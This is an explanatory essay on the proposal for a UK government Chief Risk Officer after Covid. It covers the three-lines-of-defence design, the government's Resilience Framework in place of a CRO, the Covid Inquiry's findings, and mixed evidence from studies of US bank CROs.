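# The Proposal for a UK Government Chief Risk Officer and Its Use for AI Risk

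## The proposal made after Covid

A Chief Risk Officer (CRO) is a senior official who oversees how an organisation manages all its risks. Banks and many other large companies have one. In 2020 and 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, a small group of British researchers argued that the UK government should appoint one too, to oversee how its departments prepare for pandemics, floods, blackouts, failures of new technology and many other risks. The leading advocates were Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank. In December 2022 the government instead created a Head of Resilience in the Cabinet Office and left each risk with a lead department.

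The advocates cared most about extreme risks, which *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), CLTR's main report on the subject, defines as high-impact threats with global reach. The term covers disasters that might kill a tenth or more of humanity, and existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Ord (2021), in *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach*, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at roughly one in six, with unaligned AI as the largest contributor. Readers can take the proposal seriously without accepting that estimate, because most of the case for it rests on how the UK's own system for managing risk worked before 2020.

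### The system before 2022

British emergency planning starts from a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), which grew out of an older National Risk Assessment. Officials write each risk as a scenario, normally a "reasonable worst case", and score its likelihood and impact. The government publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register, which its *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) calls the "public facing articulation" of the risks facing the country. The last edition before Covid, the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies* (2017), covered only events that could plausibly happen within the next five years. At that time, the government repeated the assessment every two years.

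The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a team in the Cabinet Office, carried out the assessment and published the register, but a lead government department managed each risk. The Home Office led on wildfires, for example, and the business department on electricity failures. The Department of Health led on pandemics. Under the UK government's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* (2011), it kept the health and social care plans and advised ministers. Lead departments also took part in the assessment. The Department of Health's *Emerging Infectious Disease* (2024), an entry from the classified assessment that the public inquiry into Covid later released, names that department as "risk assessment owner".

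The 2011 strategy did provide some oversight by giving a committee of ministers, part of the National Security Council, the task of coordinating preparations for all the main risks. But these ministers were busy with other work, whereas a chief risk officer would have no other job.

### What Covid exposed

The 2017 register treated pandemic influenza and other new diseases as separate risks. For flu, the Cabinet Office allowed for half the population falling ill and between 20,000 and 750,000 deaths. For "emerging infectious diseases", the category that would have included Covid-19, it allowed for several thousand people with symptoms and "up to 100 fatalities". The classified version gave a maximum of 200 deaths and 2,000 casualties, based on experience with SARS, an earlier coronavirus, according to an extract released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). By early 2021 Covid had killed more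 than 100,000 people in the UK.

The plan for responding was just as narrow. The UK government had written its 2011 strategy for influenza and made no provision for a lockdown. It had no plans to close borders, because modelling suggested that a 90% cut in air travel would delay the peak by only a week or two. It saw "very limited evidence" that restrictions on mass gatherings would do much against flu, and its working presumption was that it would not restrict gatherings or travel within the country. Schools would generally stay open once the virus had established itself, and people with symptoms were to stay at home.

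The officials had considered several of the measures that make up a lockdown and rejected them for use against flu, but they had no alternative for a disease that didn't behave like flu. A new strategy formally replaced the old one only in March 2026, according to the UK government's page *Responding to a UK flu pandemic*.

Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, research affiliates at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), had interviewed a dozen current and former civil servants about risk planning, mostly before the pandemic. Their paper, CSER's *Risk management in the UK* (2020), argued that the mistake about new diseases came from the way the NSRA worked. Hilton, in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, gave a Lords committee the details in February 2021:

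- In 2019 officials cut the assessment's horizon from five years to two, which shut out slow-building risks such as those from new technology.
- They left out anything less likely than a once-in-100,000-years event, even where the likelihood was close to guesswork.
- They leaned on recent events. Volcanic ash entered the assessment in 2012, after the Icelandic eruptions of 2010 and 2011, although good evidence of the danger existed from the 1700s.
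- The impact scale stopped at 5, which meant 1,000 deaths or more. An accident with 1,001 dead and a flu pandemic with 750,000 dead therefore got the same mark. Hilton reckoned that on a longer scale Covid would have scored 7 or 8.

He also found that a "reasonable worst case" could mean the worst case that it was reasonable to plan for. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson had told MPs in 2011 that a bird flu killing 60% of those infected seemed "almost unpreparable for", so planners used the Spanish flu of 1918 instead. This is a bad way to compare risks, because the severity of the scenario then depends partly on what the health service can afford, though it may be a sensible way to set a hospital budget.

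Hilton added that the UK did better than most countries. The civil servants he interviewed thought the 2017 estimates were justifiable given the evidence at the time, but he disagreed, because the World Economic Forum had warned in 2016 that a SARS-like disease could kill tens of millions.

Better methods could fix all of these faults without a new post. The argument for a CRO comes from Hilton's finding that the quality of plans varied enormously between departments. He held up as a model the Thames Estuary flood plan, which adapts to different rates of sea-level rise. The pandemic plan was fixed, and nobody revised it after a 2014 review of the evidence on gatherings. No one at the centre of government was responsible for noticing the difference. The Secretariat did little more than help departments understand the assessment, and departments had no pool of experts to consult. Hilton and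 Baylon therefore recommended a government CRO in November 2020, some months before the better-known versions of the proposal.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reached a similar diagnosis in *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (July 2024). It called leaving a pandemic-scale coronavirus out of the assessments "a fundamental error", in a passage quoted by City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry*, and blamed both the health department and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat. The Secretariat was the nearest thing the UK had to a central overseer, and it missed what the department missed, which counts against the view that a central office is enough. A CRO would need the expertise to spot such an error and the standing to insist that it be corrected.

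### The corporate model

The researchers based their proposal on enterprise risk management, the corporate practice of managing all of an organisation's risks through one system instead of separately by department. Many firms organise it as three lines of defence. In the usual arrangement, as Hilton describes it, the first line is ownership of risks, which is spread across the business so that nobody can treat risk as someone else's job. The second line is the CRO, a board-level executive who runs the risk assessment and makes sure that every part of the firm acts on it. The third line is an audit function, somewhat removed from daily work, which reports to the board on whether the system works. In a bank, for example, a trading desk is responsible for the losses it might make. The CRO can challenge the desk's limits but does not trade, and the auditors examine both.

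Ord adds that corporate CROs get much of their authority from reporting to both the chief executive and the chair of the board's risk committee, who is usually independent. A chief executive who dislikes the CRO's warnings therefore cannot easily suppress them. Ord calls the three-lines structure best practice in industry and bases his argument on that status, which does not show how well corporate CROs perform.

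### The design for government

Ord had offered an earlier version of his scheme to the same Lords committee. In *Three lines of defence*, a Deputy National Security Adviser for extreme risks was responsible for the second line. The working paper gave the job to a CRO, with the same staff and budget. Ord, Mercer and nine colleagues then published *Future Proof* on 2 June 2021. The government's Integrated Review of security and foreign policy had just promised a national resilience strategy, which they hoped to shape.

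The first line would be the departments themselves, with eight new Risk Ownership Units inside them. Ord specified each one:

| Unit | Home | Main task | Staff | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Business department | Foresight and technical expertise | 3 | £260,000 |
| Biological security | Health department or its new health protection institute | Weapons and laboratory threats as well as natural disease | 6 | £514,000 |
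| Extreme climate change | Business or environment department | The roughly 5% chance of warming above six degrees | 3 | £259,000 |
| Defence and cybersecurity | Ministry of Defence | Safety of military software, scenario exercises | 3 | £272,000 |
| Electrical grid | Business department or Cabinet Office | Storms, electromagnetic pulses, digital intrusion | 2 | £182,000 |
| Research | UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder | Commissioning studies, better forecasting | 3 | £248,000 |
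| Risk management | Cabinet Office or Treasury | Reform of the NSRA and of spending rules | 2 | £182,000 |
| International | Foreign Office | Treaties and cooperation abroad | 2 | £172,000 |

The departmental units would be tiny, typically with a head and two coordinators, one to deal with the CRO's office and one with the rest of the department. Such a unit could press colleagues to strengthen the grid, but could not do the work itself. Ord insisted that the units belong wholly to their departments, not to the CRO.

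The second line would be the CRO and an Office for Risk Management with ten other staff, ideally an extension of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat. Ord and *Future Proof* give the office the same powers and duties, in almost the same words:

- take overall responsibility for risk management across government;
- assign responsibility for risks to ministers, and hold them to account for their response;
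- check that departmental plans are fit for purpose, and lend departments expert help;
- run regular vulnerability assessments, which ask how strong existing defences are and how fast a disaster would unfold, as well as how likely it is;
- carry out the recommendations of the independent institute that forms the third line;
- help to improve risk management in other countries.

The working paper adds training for departments to the proposal. Ord also wanted the CRO to have the vocal support of the Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service, and to care more about extreme risks than about short-term emergencies or their own career.

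*Future Proof*, by Ord and colleagues, keeps ministers accountable for their departments' risks, so the CRO's "overall responsibility" means being the single point of accountability for the system rather than owning the risks. In a pandemic, for example, the health secretary would answer for the plan, and the CRO would answer for whether anyone had asked why it covered only flu. *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy* (Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer, 2022) repeated the point in February 2022, comparing the CRO to a conductor, who "is not expected to moonlight as a soloist". Shortly before, the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) had backed a version of the CRO proposal.

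It is less clear how an official would hold a minister to account. Ministers answer to Parliament and the prime minister, and the list of powers contains no sanction against one who ignores the CRO. The proposal addresses this with a second reporting line. In Ord's version, the CRO reports to both the Cabinet Secretary and the chair of a new Oversight Committee, who is also the head of the independent institute. *Future Proof* would also allow a parliamentarian to chair the committee. This gives the CRO somewhere to take a complaint, which is probably quite valuable, but no power to compel anyone.

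The third line would be a National Extreme Risks Institute, outside government, with 13 staff. Ord and colleagues wanted it to make its own assessments of extreme risks, probe departments' plans for weak points, and point out risks that no minister is clearly responsible for. They cite Switzerland, where the government sends its national risk assessment to an independent institute for a second opinion. Staff would need security clearance to see confidential material.

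The two 2021 documents differ on how the institute would keep its independence. Ord's working paper would have the institute raise its own funds and submit its recommendations to the CRO. *Future Proof* prefers an endowment and would make the institute accountable to Parliament. This is closer to the corporate model, where auditors report to the board and not to the officer they audit. In Ord's version, the head of the institute would also audit the CRO's work, advise the CRO, and chair the committee that supervises the CRO, which are roles a company would normally try to keep separate.

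### What it would cost

Ord costed the scheme in detail, including each post and office space. The eight units would cost £2.08 million a year, the CRO's office £999,000 and the institute £1.02 million. The CRO's salary would be £120,000. He gives the total as £4.12 million, though the printed figures add up to £4.10 million. He also wanted £4.14 million for the CRO's first actions: £2.19 million for AI posts, £1.63 million for defence and cyber security, and £318,000 for biosecurity. The two totals come to £8.26 million, which *Future Proof* rounds to £8.3 million a year.

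Ord describes the £4.14 million in one place as money for "initial changes" and in another as an annual sum. It seems to be annual, since nearly all of it pays salaries. *Future Proof* lists some of the same items again, such as a team to run scenario exercises, as separate recommendations with their own prices, so adding up that report's figures counts them twice.

The £8.3 million total also leaves out the expensive proposals. Ord did not estimate the cost of protecting the electricity grid or of a research fund, and for genetic sequencing of undiagnosed infections across the NHS he gave only an estimate of £100 a sample. The £8.3 million would pay for a system to identify and assign work, but for little of the work itself.

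Ord and colleagues compare this running cost with the cost of Covid. The official forecast of the 2020/21 deficit rose from £55 billion in March 2020 to £394 billion that November. The difference of £339 billion would pay for the scheme for about 41,000 years, so the scheme would break even if it cut the yearly chance of a loss on that scale by one in 41,000. The running cost is therefore a poor reason to reject the proposal. However, this argument depends on the scheme reducing the risk at all, and the calculation excludes what departments would have to spend once a CRO started finding fault with their plans.

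### Accountability before coordination

Proponents of a CRO argue that fixing the NSRA and giving departments more money would not be enough, because extreme risks lose out to what they call the "tyranny of the urgent". A minister always has something more pressing than a disaster that may not come for decades, and gets little credit for preventing one. Attention rises after a crisis and then falls, a pattern the joint paper of 2022 calls "panic/neglect cycles". Each department can have understandable reasons for neglecting its extreme risks, and nobody has to explain the overall neglect because nobody is responsible for it. A CRO would have that responsibility.

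Ord and colleagues consider the objection that three lines of defence would create a silo, another institution with its own staff and priorities, separate from the departments that do the work. They reply that the problem is "less one of coordination, and more one of establishing clear accountability". They argue that without the structure, nobody checks risk owners or makes them plan. They propose that the Oversight Committee handle coordination by bringing the three lines together.

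The reply is only partly convincing. A government can indeed coordinate very well and still have no one who answers for a bad plan, and the ministerial committee of 2011 is a fair example. But the worry about silos is also about accountability. Once a CRO exists, a department may decide that extreme risks are now the CRO's responsibility, which is what the corporate model tries to prevent. The design's better safeguard is its requirement that the units belong to their departments and that ministers remain responsible for their risks, which would do more than a committee.

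As a lighter option, *Future Proof* ends by suggesting that the government could widen the remit of the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending for Parliament, to cover the third line instead of creating the new institute. The authors say this would keep an independent audit but lose the specialist knowledge of extreme risks. They offer no equivalent substitute for the CRO, which suggests that they consider that role more essential than the institute.

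## What the government adopted and what it left out

### The Lords' version

The proposal reached Parliament through a House of Lords committee on risk, which heard 85 witnesses between November 2020 and June 2021. Most witnesses who discussed the lead-department system thought it sound in principle, because it is the simplest way to decide which department handles each risk, but they were much less happy with how it worked. Charlotte Pickles, director of the think tank Reform, told the committee that the Department for Education had no specific policy for a pandemic, presumably because pandemics were the health department's responsibility.

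The Civil Contingencies Secretariat could encourage departments to plan together and settle disputes between them, but it could not compel them, and it did not formally audit their plans. Its director, Roger Hargreaves, called its approach "carrot rather than stick". The government had suspended the ministerial sub-committee on these risks in July 2019, about six months before Covid reached Britain.

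In December 2021 the House of Lords committee recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, headed by a Government Chief Risk Officer. The office would be a non-departmental body, working at arm's length from ministers. It would set standards of preparation, audit departments against them, commission research and publish its own assessments of the country's preparedness. Ministers would sign off annual reports on the audits and lay them before Parliament for debate. The committee also wanted a spending target for resilience based on the office's work, because it thought the Treasury's rules for appraising projects favoured short-term gains.

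Ord's CRO sat inside government and oversaw departments, while a separate institute audited everyone, including the CRO. The Lords gave one office both roles. An office that audits departments against its own standards is badly placed to notice that the standards are wrong. If it had accepted in 2017 that the country only needed a plan for flu, it would have passed a health department that had no other pandemic plan. But a CRO outside the civil service hierarchy could criticise departments in public, which a Cabinet Office official normally can't.

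Some witnesses had asked for a resilience minister instead. The committee rejected that on the advice of Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet Office minister. He said no such minister would have the rank to make the Chancellor and the prime minister spend more on things that were not happening. His argument applies at least as strongly to an official. Letwin instead proposed an independent body with powers set out in law. The committee adopted the idea of independence, but its recommendation did not mention a statute.

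### A polite deferral

In the spring of 2022, the Government Actuary's Department discussed the idea on an official blog in *Should the UK have a Chief Risk Officer?* (2022). The government had already responded formally in March, in its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022). It rejected two of the committee's thirty recommendations outright, but the CRO was not one of them. Ministers agreed with the principle of stronger accountability and promised "further consideration" of both the office and the CRO. They would wait for the Covid Inquiry and for a review of crisis capabilities by Matthew Rycroft, the top official at the Home Office.

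Ministers made one real argument in the reply, that any change should avoid "unintentionally diminishing the accountability of those most responsible for managing risk". Ord had tried to address this worry by leaving risks with departments, and the Lords did the same. The objection is therefore weaker against their versions of a CRO, but it still has some force because officials may blur the distinction between owning a risk and overseeing it.

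The government accepted several of the smaller requests. It set up a new sub-committee of ministers to replace the one it had suspended, agreed to a yearly parliamentary debate on the NSRA, and said it would pilot common standards for judging emergency preparedness. It also pointed to existing work in the Treasury, where a Risk Centre of Excellence was about to appoint a head of the government's risk management profession.

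### Oversight without an officer

In July 2022 the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, published *Managing extreme risks*, which proposed a version of the three lines without a CRO. The institute wanted permanent secretaries, the civil servants who run departments, to be explicitly responsible for contingency planning. That would put a named official in charge of the first line alongside the minister.

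For the second line of defence, the institute proposed a stronger Cabinet Office unit with the power to assess departments' preparedness and hold them to account. According to *Government needs ‘fundamental culture change’ to risk management after Covid* (Dunton, 2022), the unit would be separate from the team that responds to crises, so that long-term risks would get proper attention. A senior minister would convene a new cabinet committee to settle trade-offs between departments. The National Audit Office and a new joint committee of MPs and peers would provide the audit. The institute also asked the government to consider an external body of experts, which Dunton describes as effectively a fourth line of defence.

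Dunton read the scheme as apparently endorsing the position of Alex Chisholm, the civil service's chief operating officer, who was reluctant to create a cross-government CRO. The unit would have most of the powers that Ord wanted for the CRO's office, and perhaps more, since the institute said explicitly that the unit should hold departments to account. It would lack a single senior person whose reputation depends on the result, which was a large part of the original argument for a CRO. Even so, creating a unit with real powers would be a bigger change than appointing a CRO who had none.

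### The Resilience Framework

The government published its Resilience Framework on 19 December 2022. It had promised a strategy, and the change of name did not go unnoticed. Compared with the scheme that Ord and his colleagues had proposed, the result looked like this:

| Proposed in 2021 | Adopted in the Framework |
|---|---|
| A CRO responsible for risk management across government | A Head of Resilience who guides practice, supports standards and tests plans |
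| An Office for Risk Management | A Resilience Directorate in the Cabinet Office |
| An Oversight Committee with an independent chair | A resilience sub-committee of the National Security Council, made up of ministers |
| An independent institute that audits the system | No institute, but a larger role for outside advisers |
| Risk Ownership Units inside departments | No new units; lead departments keep their risks, with clearer roles by 2025 |
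| Independent scrutiny reported to Parliament | An annual statement to Parliament by the government itself |
| Reform of the NSRA | A horizon of five years instead of two for some risks, several scenarios for some risks, and separate treatment of slow-building "chronic" risks |

Several of these changes were useful. The five-year horizon partly reversed the 2019 cut that Hilton had criticised. Using several scenarios for one risk might have helped before Covid, when planners had a detailed plan for only one kind of pandemic. The Resilience Directorate, created in September 2022, took over prevention and preparation from the old Secretariat. A separate COBR Unit, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms where ministers meet in a crisis, ran the response to emergencies. This separation, which the Institute for Government had recommended in July, directly addressed the complaint that urgent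 work always pushes out important work.

The Head of Resilience is harder to judge. *Government to create new head of resilience role* (Markson, 2022) described the job as overseeing departments' emergency planning, but the official remit is narrower. Under the UK Government's Framework, the Head of Resilience would guide best practice, "support adherence" to standards, and test planning "in a meaningful and proportionate way". The power to test plans is real oversight, which the Secretariat had never had much of. But the government also promised that the Head of Resilience would not "duplicate or cut across" the responsibilities of lead departments or of existing senior officials. Ord's CRO was supposed to assign risks to ministers and hold them to account, and it is difficult to see how anyone could do that without cutting across existing responsibilities.

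In the Framework, "CRO" stands for Chief Resilience Officer, a proposed local post in charge of emergency planning in each area of England.

### Why departments kept their risks

Ministers defended the lead-department model by arguing that responsibility should lie with "those best placed to discharge them". The environment department knows about floods and the energy department knows the grid companies, while a central office would have to learn about them second-hand. The departments also have the budgets and legal powers to act on a risk. The government claimed that the model worked well "in the vast majority of cases".

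The Framework acknowledged that Covid had affected every part of the economy, and that there had been little planning outside the health sector because the government had treated a pandemic as a health emergency. It accepted that roles might have to change for a small number of complex or catastrophic risks. Advocates of a CRO cared most about those risks, so the concession covers much of their case.

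The argument is a convincing defence of departmental ownership, but it does not explain why there is no CRO, because Ord, the Lords and the Institute for Government all wanted departments to keep ownership. They objected that nobody with authority checked the departments' work, and expertise does little to fix that. The health department had more expertise on infectious disease than any other department, and it still planned for the wrong disease.

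### CLTR's conditions

In the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework*, published two days after the Framework, James Ginns and Sophie Dannreuther called the Framework a welcome first step. They praised the new Directorate, the annual statement and the promise of clear ownership for every risk. Their main criticism was that the government still did too little to separate the people who own risks from those who oversee them and those who provide independent assurance. They noted that the Framework mentioned neither the three lines of defence nor a CRO.

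They wrote that a Head of Resilience could amount to a Chief Risk Officer if the post had a clear and fully empowered oversight role and two reporting lines. One would go to the chair of the ministerial sub-committee, ideally the prime minister, and the other to the chair of an independent resilience institute. They suggested modelling the institute on the Climate Change Committee, a statutory body that advises on emissions targets and reports to Parliament on the government's progress.

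CLTR also thought five years was too short a horizon for chronic catastrophic and existential risks, and asked for 15 to 25 years. It wanted officials to examine how vulnerable the country was to each risk, then give named owners deadlines for closing the gaps. CLTR found it unclear where the money for that work would come from.

### What witnesses told Parliament in 2023

On 27 March 2023, Ginns repeated the case in person to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, which is made up of MPs and peers. In evidence published as *UK Resilience* (2023), he used the example of a new pathogen. He said that someone with enough power outside the responsible department should oversee its work on the disease, and that independent experts accountable to Parliament should scrutinise both the department and the overseer. Without this, he expected departments to keep working in silos and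 risks to keep "incubating under the surface".

Lord Harris of Haringey, a Labour peer who chaired the National Preparedness Commission, told the committee that Mary Jones, the new resilience director, was "extremely good" but in a weak position. She reported to both the deputy national security adviser and the head of strategy in the Cabinet Office, an arrangement that in his view "never inspires confidence". She also had to persuade directors-general in other departments, a grade above her, to take resilience seriously. When Margaret Beckett, the chair, asked whether the job should have gone to a director-general, Harris agreed that this would have been important.

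CLTR and Harris meant different things by a dual reporting line. CLTR wanted the second line to lead outside government, whereas Harris was describing Jones's arrangement, in which she reported to two officials. If the officials disagreed, she would have two sets of instructions, and if they agreed to drop a problem, she had nobody else to tell. Harris's criticism therefore doesn't count against CLTR's design and, if anything, supports it.

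Harris accepted that lead departments should use their expertise, but he feared that they might grow too close to the industries they deal with and that nobody else would check their work. He wanted something at the centre of government "marking the homework". But he also called the Cabinet Office "quite a weak central department", and he credited much of the past success in this field to two ministers, Letwin and David Lidington, who were senior enough to make colleagues act. If he is right, a CRO in the Cabinet Office would depend heavily on the support of a minister with similar seniority. Harris leaned towards a law, and quoted Letwin's idea of a national resilience act modelled on the Climate Change Act, which would oblige every department to prepare and create a committee to monitor them.

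Ginns and Harris differed slightly over the new structure. Ginns welcomed the split between the Resilience Directorate and the COBR Unit because government had neglected long-term risks. Harris understood the reason for the split but worried that lessons from real emergencies would not reach the planners, and that dividing the old Secretariat's staff between two teams would achieve little without more staff.

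### The first annual statement

The government had listed the annual statement among its actions for the Framework's first year. By September 2023 it had not appeared, and Harris asked in the Lords when it would (Parallel Parliament, 2023). Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, delivered it on 4 December, together with a progress report.

By then the government had appointed a Head of Resilience, who ran the Resilience Directorate. The UK Government (2023) described the purpose of the post as driving "collaboration and coordination" among people working on resilience inside and outside government. This description is softer than the Framework's, which had mentioned testing plans. It also revives the earlier disagreement with Ord and colleagues, who had said that the problem was accountability more than coordination.

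Other arrangements had become clearer. Dowden chaired the new sub-committee of the National Security Council, which gave resilience a minister of the rank Harris had asked for. In August the government had published a revised list of the lead department for each risk. Officials could now update the NSRA whenever they needed to instead of at fixed intervals, and they had begun a separate analysis of chronic risks, including climate change and the threats posed by AI.

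However, lead departments still assessed the likelihood and impact of their own risks. The government said that other departments, scientists and independent experts challenged these assessments. Such challenge is valuable, and is probably the part of the system that has improved most since 2017. But a department can still disregard it unless somebody has the authority to overrule the department.

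In its reply to the update, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience credited the government with useful work abroad but again asked for a domestic framework based on the three lines, with a government CRO and a National Resilience Institute. The government had made progress on almost everything else over the year but had not changed its position on those two proposals.

### The Covid Inquiry's answer

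The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, did not recommend a CRO, but it went further in one respect than those who had. It recommended that the government abolish the lead-department model for "whole-system" emergencies, those that, like Covid, involve nearly every part of the state. The Cabinet Office would lead preparations for these emergencies, monitor other departments, help them correct problems, and take unresolved ones to a committee of senior ministers.

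The Inquiry also wanted simpler committees, a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, regular published reports on preparedness, and "red teams" of outsiders to challenge the government's plans and assumptions. Its final recommendation was to create an independent statutory body to advise the UK's governments on preparing for whole-system emergencies and to assess their progress. Because legislation takes time, the Inquiry asked for an interim body within a year.

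Unlike Ord's scheme, these recommendations mix the three lines. For the worst emergencies, the Cabinet Office would both lead the planning and monitor it, so it would partly be checking its own work. That makes the independent body more important than it would be under a CRO, because nobody else would be in a position to tell the Cabinet Office it was wrong. The Inquiry had good reason to worry about this, because it had found that the Civil Contingencies Secretariat shared the health department's blind spot.

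In its formal response, the UK Government said that its review of national resilience, announced as soon as the report appeared, would consider the recommendations. It reported that it now had a single Cabinet committee for resilience, the National Security Council (Resilience), and that officials had strengthened the national risk assessment with more external challenge and designed a national programme of exercises. These steps address the Inquiry's complaints about muddled committees and untested plans, but they leave the government in charge of judging its own preparedness.

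The review led to the Resilience Action Plan of July 2025. In it, the government promised to keep measuring how resilient the country is, to help businesses, charities and households prepare, and to strengthen the public bodies that deal with emergencies. The plan did not create a CRO. The Inquiry had allowed a year for setting up an interim independent body, and that year ended in the same month, apparently without one.

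Since then, changes to the general system have focused more on skills than on structure. In April 2026, new national occupational standards set out what people who work in resilience should be able to do, including at senior and executive levels. CIR Magazine's *New national standards aim to boost UK resilience* quotes Roger Hargreaves, director of the COBR Unit, as saying that they gave the workforce a "recognised national benchmark". Hargreaves had been the Secretariat's director when the Lords committee took its evidence. Better training should improve departments' plans, but the standards give nobody new authority over a department that plans badly.

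### Whether a CRO now exists

By December 2026 the government had not appointed a Chief Risk Officer. Two officials do parts of the job. The head of the risk management profession collects information from departments and looks for problems that many of them share, but has no general authority over how they manage their risks. The Head of Resilience is closer to the proposed role, with a directorate, a brief that covers all civil emergencies, and some role in testing plans.

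The Head of Resilience does not meet CLTR's own conditions for a CRO. The government designed the post to support lead departments and promised it would not cut across them, so it falls well short of the first condition, fully empowered oversight. It cannot yet meet the second, because there is no independent institute for the Head of Resilience to report to.

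## Whether a Chief Risk Officer would reduce risk

Britain has never had a government CRO, so the case for one relies on the experience of companies. In *How to turn the UK into "resilient Britain"*, Ginns (2024) urged the government to copy two practices from big business, the three lines of defence and the CRO, and credited the private sector's systematic approach to risk with dramatic safety improvements in industries like aviation. Those improvements are weak evidence about the effect of CROs in particular. The most direct evidence comes from American banks, and it is mixed.

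### What happened in banks

The most encouraging results come from Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, who followed 72 listed US bank holding companies from the mid-1990s to 2010. These companies held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. Ellul and Yerramilli built an index of each bank's risk management from six facts:

- whether the bank had a CRO;
- whether the CRO was an executive officer;
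- whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives;
- how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance;
- whether that committee met more often than average.

They then compared the index with "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk the following year was about 13% lower. Banks that scored well in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during the financial crisis.

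A cautious bank might both take fewer risks and give its CRO more power, in which case the CRO would not be the cause of the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli tested for this and concluded that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not explain the whole result. But some of their other findings suggest that a bank's culture matters a lot. Banks that did badly in the Russian crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the next decade and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. High-scoring banks also seemed at first to hold fewer of the mortgage securities behind the 2008 crisis, but the link stopped being statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed more fully for bank size.

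Under a fairly generous definition, every bank in the sample had a CRO by 2008, so having one cannot explain why some banks did better than others that year. The index mostly measures how important the CRO was.

Reporting lines may matter too. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined 372 US banks between July 2007 and December 2008. Whether the CRO sat on the executive board made no significant difference to share returns. However, banks did significantly better than others if their CRO reported directly to the board of directors, and significantly worse if the CRO reported to the chief executive. This is the nearest thing to direct support for Ord's idea that a CRO needs a reporting line outside the executive, but the sample is tiny. Data on reporting lines were available for 85 banks, and the CRO reported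 to the board at seven of them and to the chief executive at six.

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) studied the derivatives held by 157 large US banks between 1995 and 2010. Banks with a CRO used substantially more of the riskiest kinds, such as credit derivatives, but no more of the older and safer ones, according to a summary by the University of Toronto. JP Morgan's credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between 2002, when it promoted a CRO, and 2008.

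The paper gives two explanations. One is that risk managers, who had lost influence during the boom of the 1990s, regained it by promising to maximise profits for a given level of risk instead of keeping risk low. The other is that trading desk managers policed themselves less once a senior colleague was in charge of risk, which the paper calls "organizational licensing".

A bank that plans to expand into complicated products has good reason to appoint a CRO first, so CRO appointments and derivatives could be correlated without one causing the other. Pernell also acknowledges a puzzle about Canada, where many banks appointed CROs before the crisis and got into much less trouble with derivatives.

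The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 later made a better test possible. Under the Act, regulators required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a CRO as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that already complied with banks that had to change. Risk fell in both groups after 2010, but no further at the banks that had to change. Share prices became more volatile at banks that had to appoint a CRO, relative to the other group, although this result disappeared when the crisis years of 2008 and 2009 were excluded.

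The same researchers later extended the data to 2018 and ran 120 versions of the test, covering both CROs and risk committees. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports that risk was significantly lower in 3% of these versions, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in the other 83%. Chance would produce a few significant results in each direction, so the 3% is not evidence of a benefit.

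The American rules required the CRO to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, which is close to the double reporting line that Ord recommended. The result is therefore some evidence against his proposal. But the researchers could not tell from public documents whether banks followed this reporting rule. Also, only four banks in the 2019 version had to appoint a CRO, while 19 already had one, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

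Balasubramanyan and colleagues think their results complement those of Ellul and Yerramilli, and this seems right. Appointing a CRO probably achieves little by itself, but a CRO with high status and some independence may achieve more. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out that JPMorgan had both a CRO and a board risk committee when it lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy in 2012. This suggests that renaming Britain's Head of Resilience would achieve very little unless the post also became more powerful.

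### A popular model with little evidence behind it

Schuett (2023), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, a paper on how AI companies could use the three lines of defence, found no high-quality studies of whether the model reduces risk. The model dates from around the turn of the century and became much more popular after the 2008 crisis, when regulators began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. There is some evidence for the third line, internal audit, alone. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinationals in Germany, for example, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, though this measures only what the managers believed.

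Schuett also collects the main criticisms. People in the second line may sit too close to the profit-makers and pick up their attitudes, or lack the expertise to challenge them. They may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Extra layers of oversight cost money and slow decisions. The model can also create a false sense of security, because each person in charge may assume that another is dealing with the problem. The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards made a similar complaint about false comfort in 2013.

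Schuett thinks these are real shortcomings but not reasons to abandon the model. He thinks its success depends mainly on how an organisation implements it. He may well be right, but this makes the model hard to test, because its supporters can blame any failure on poor implementation.

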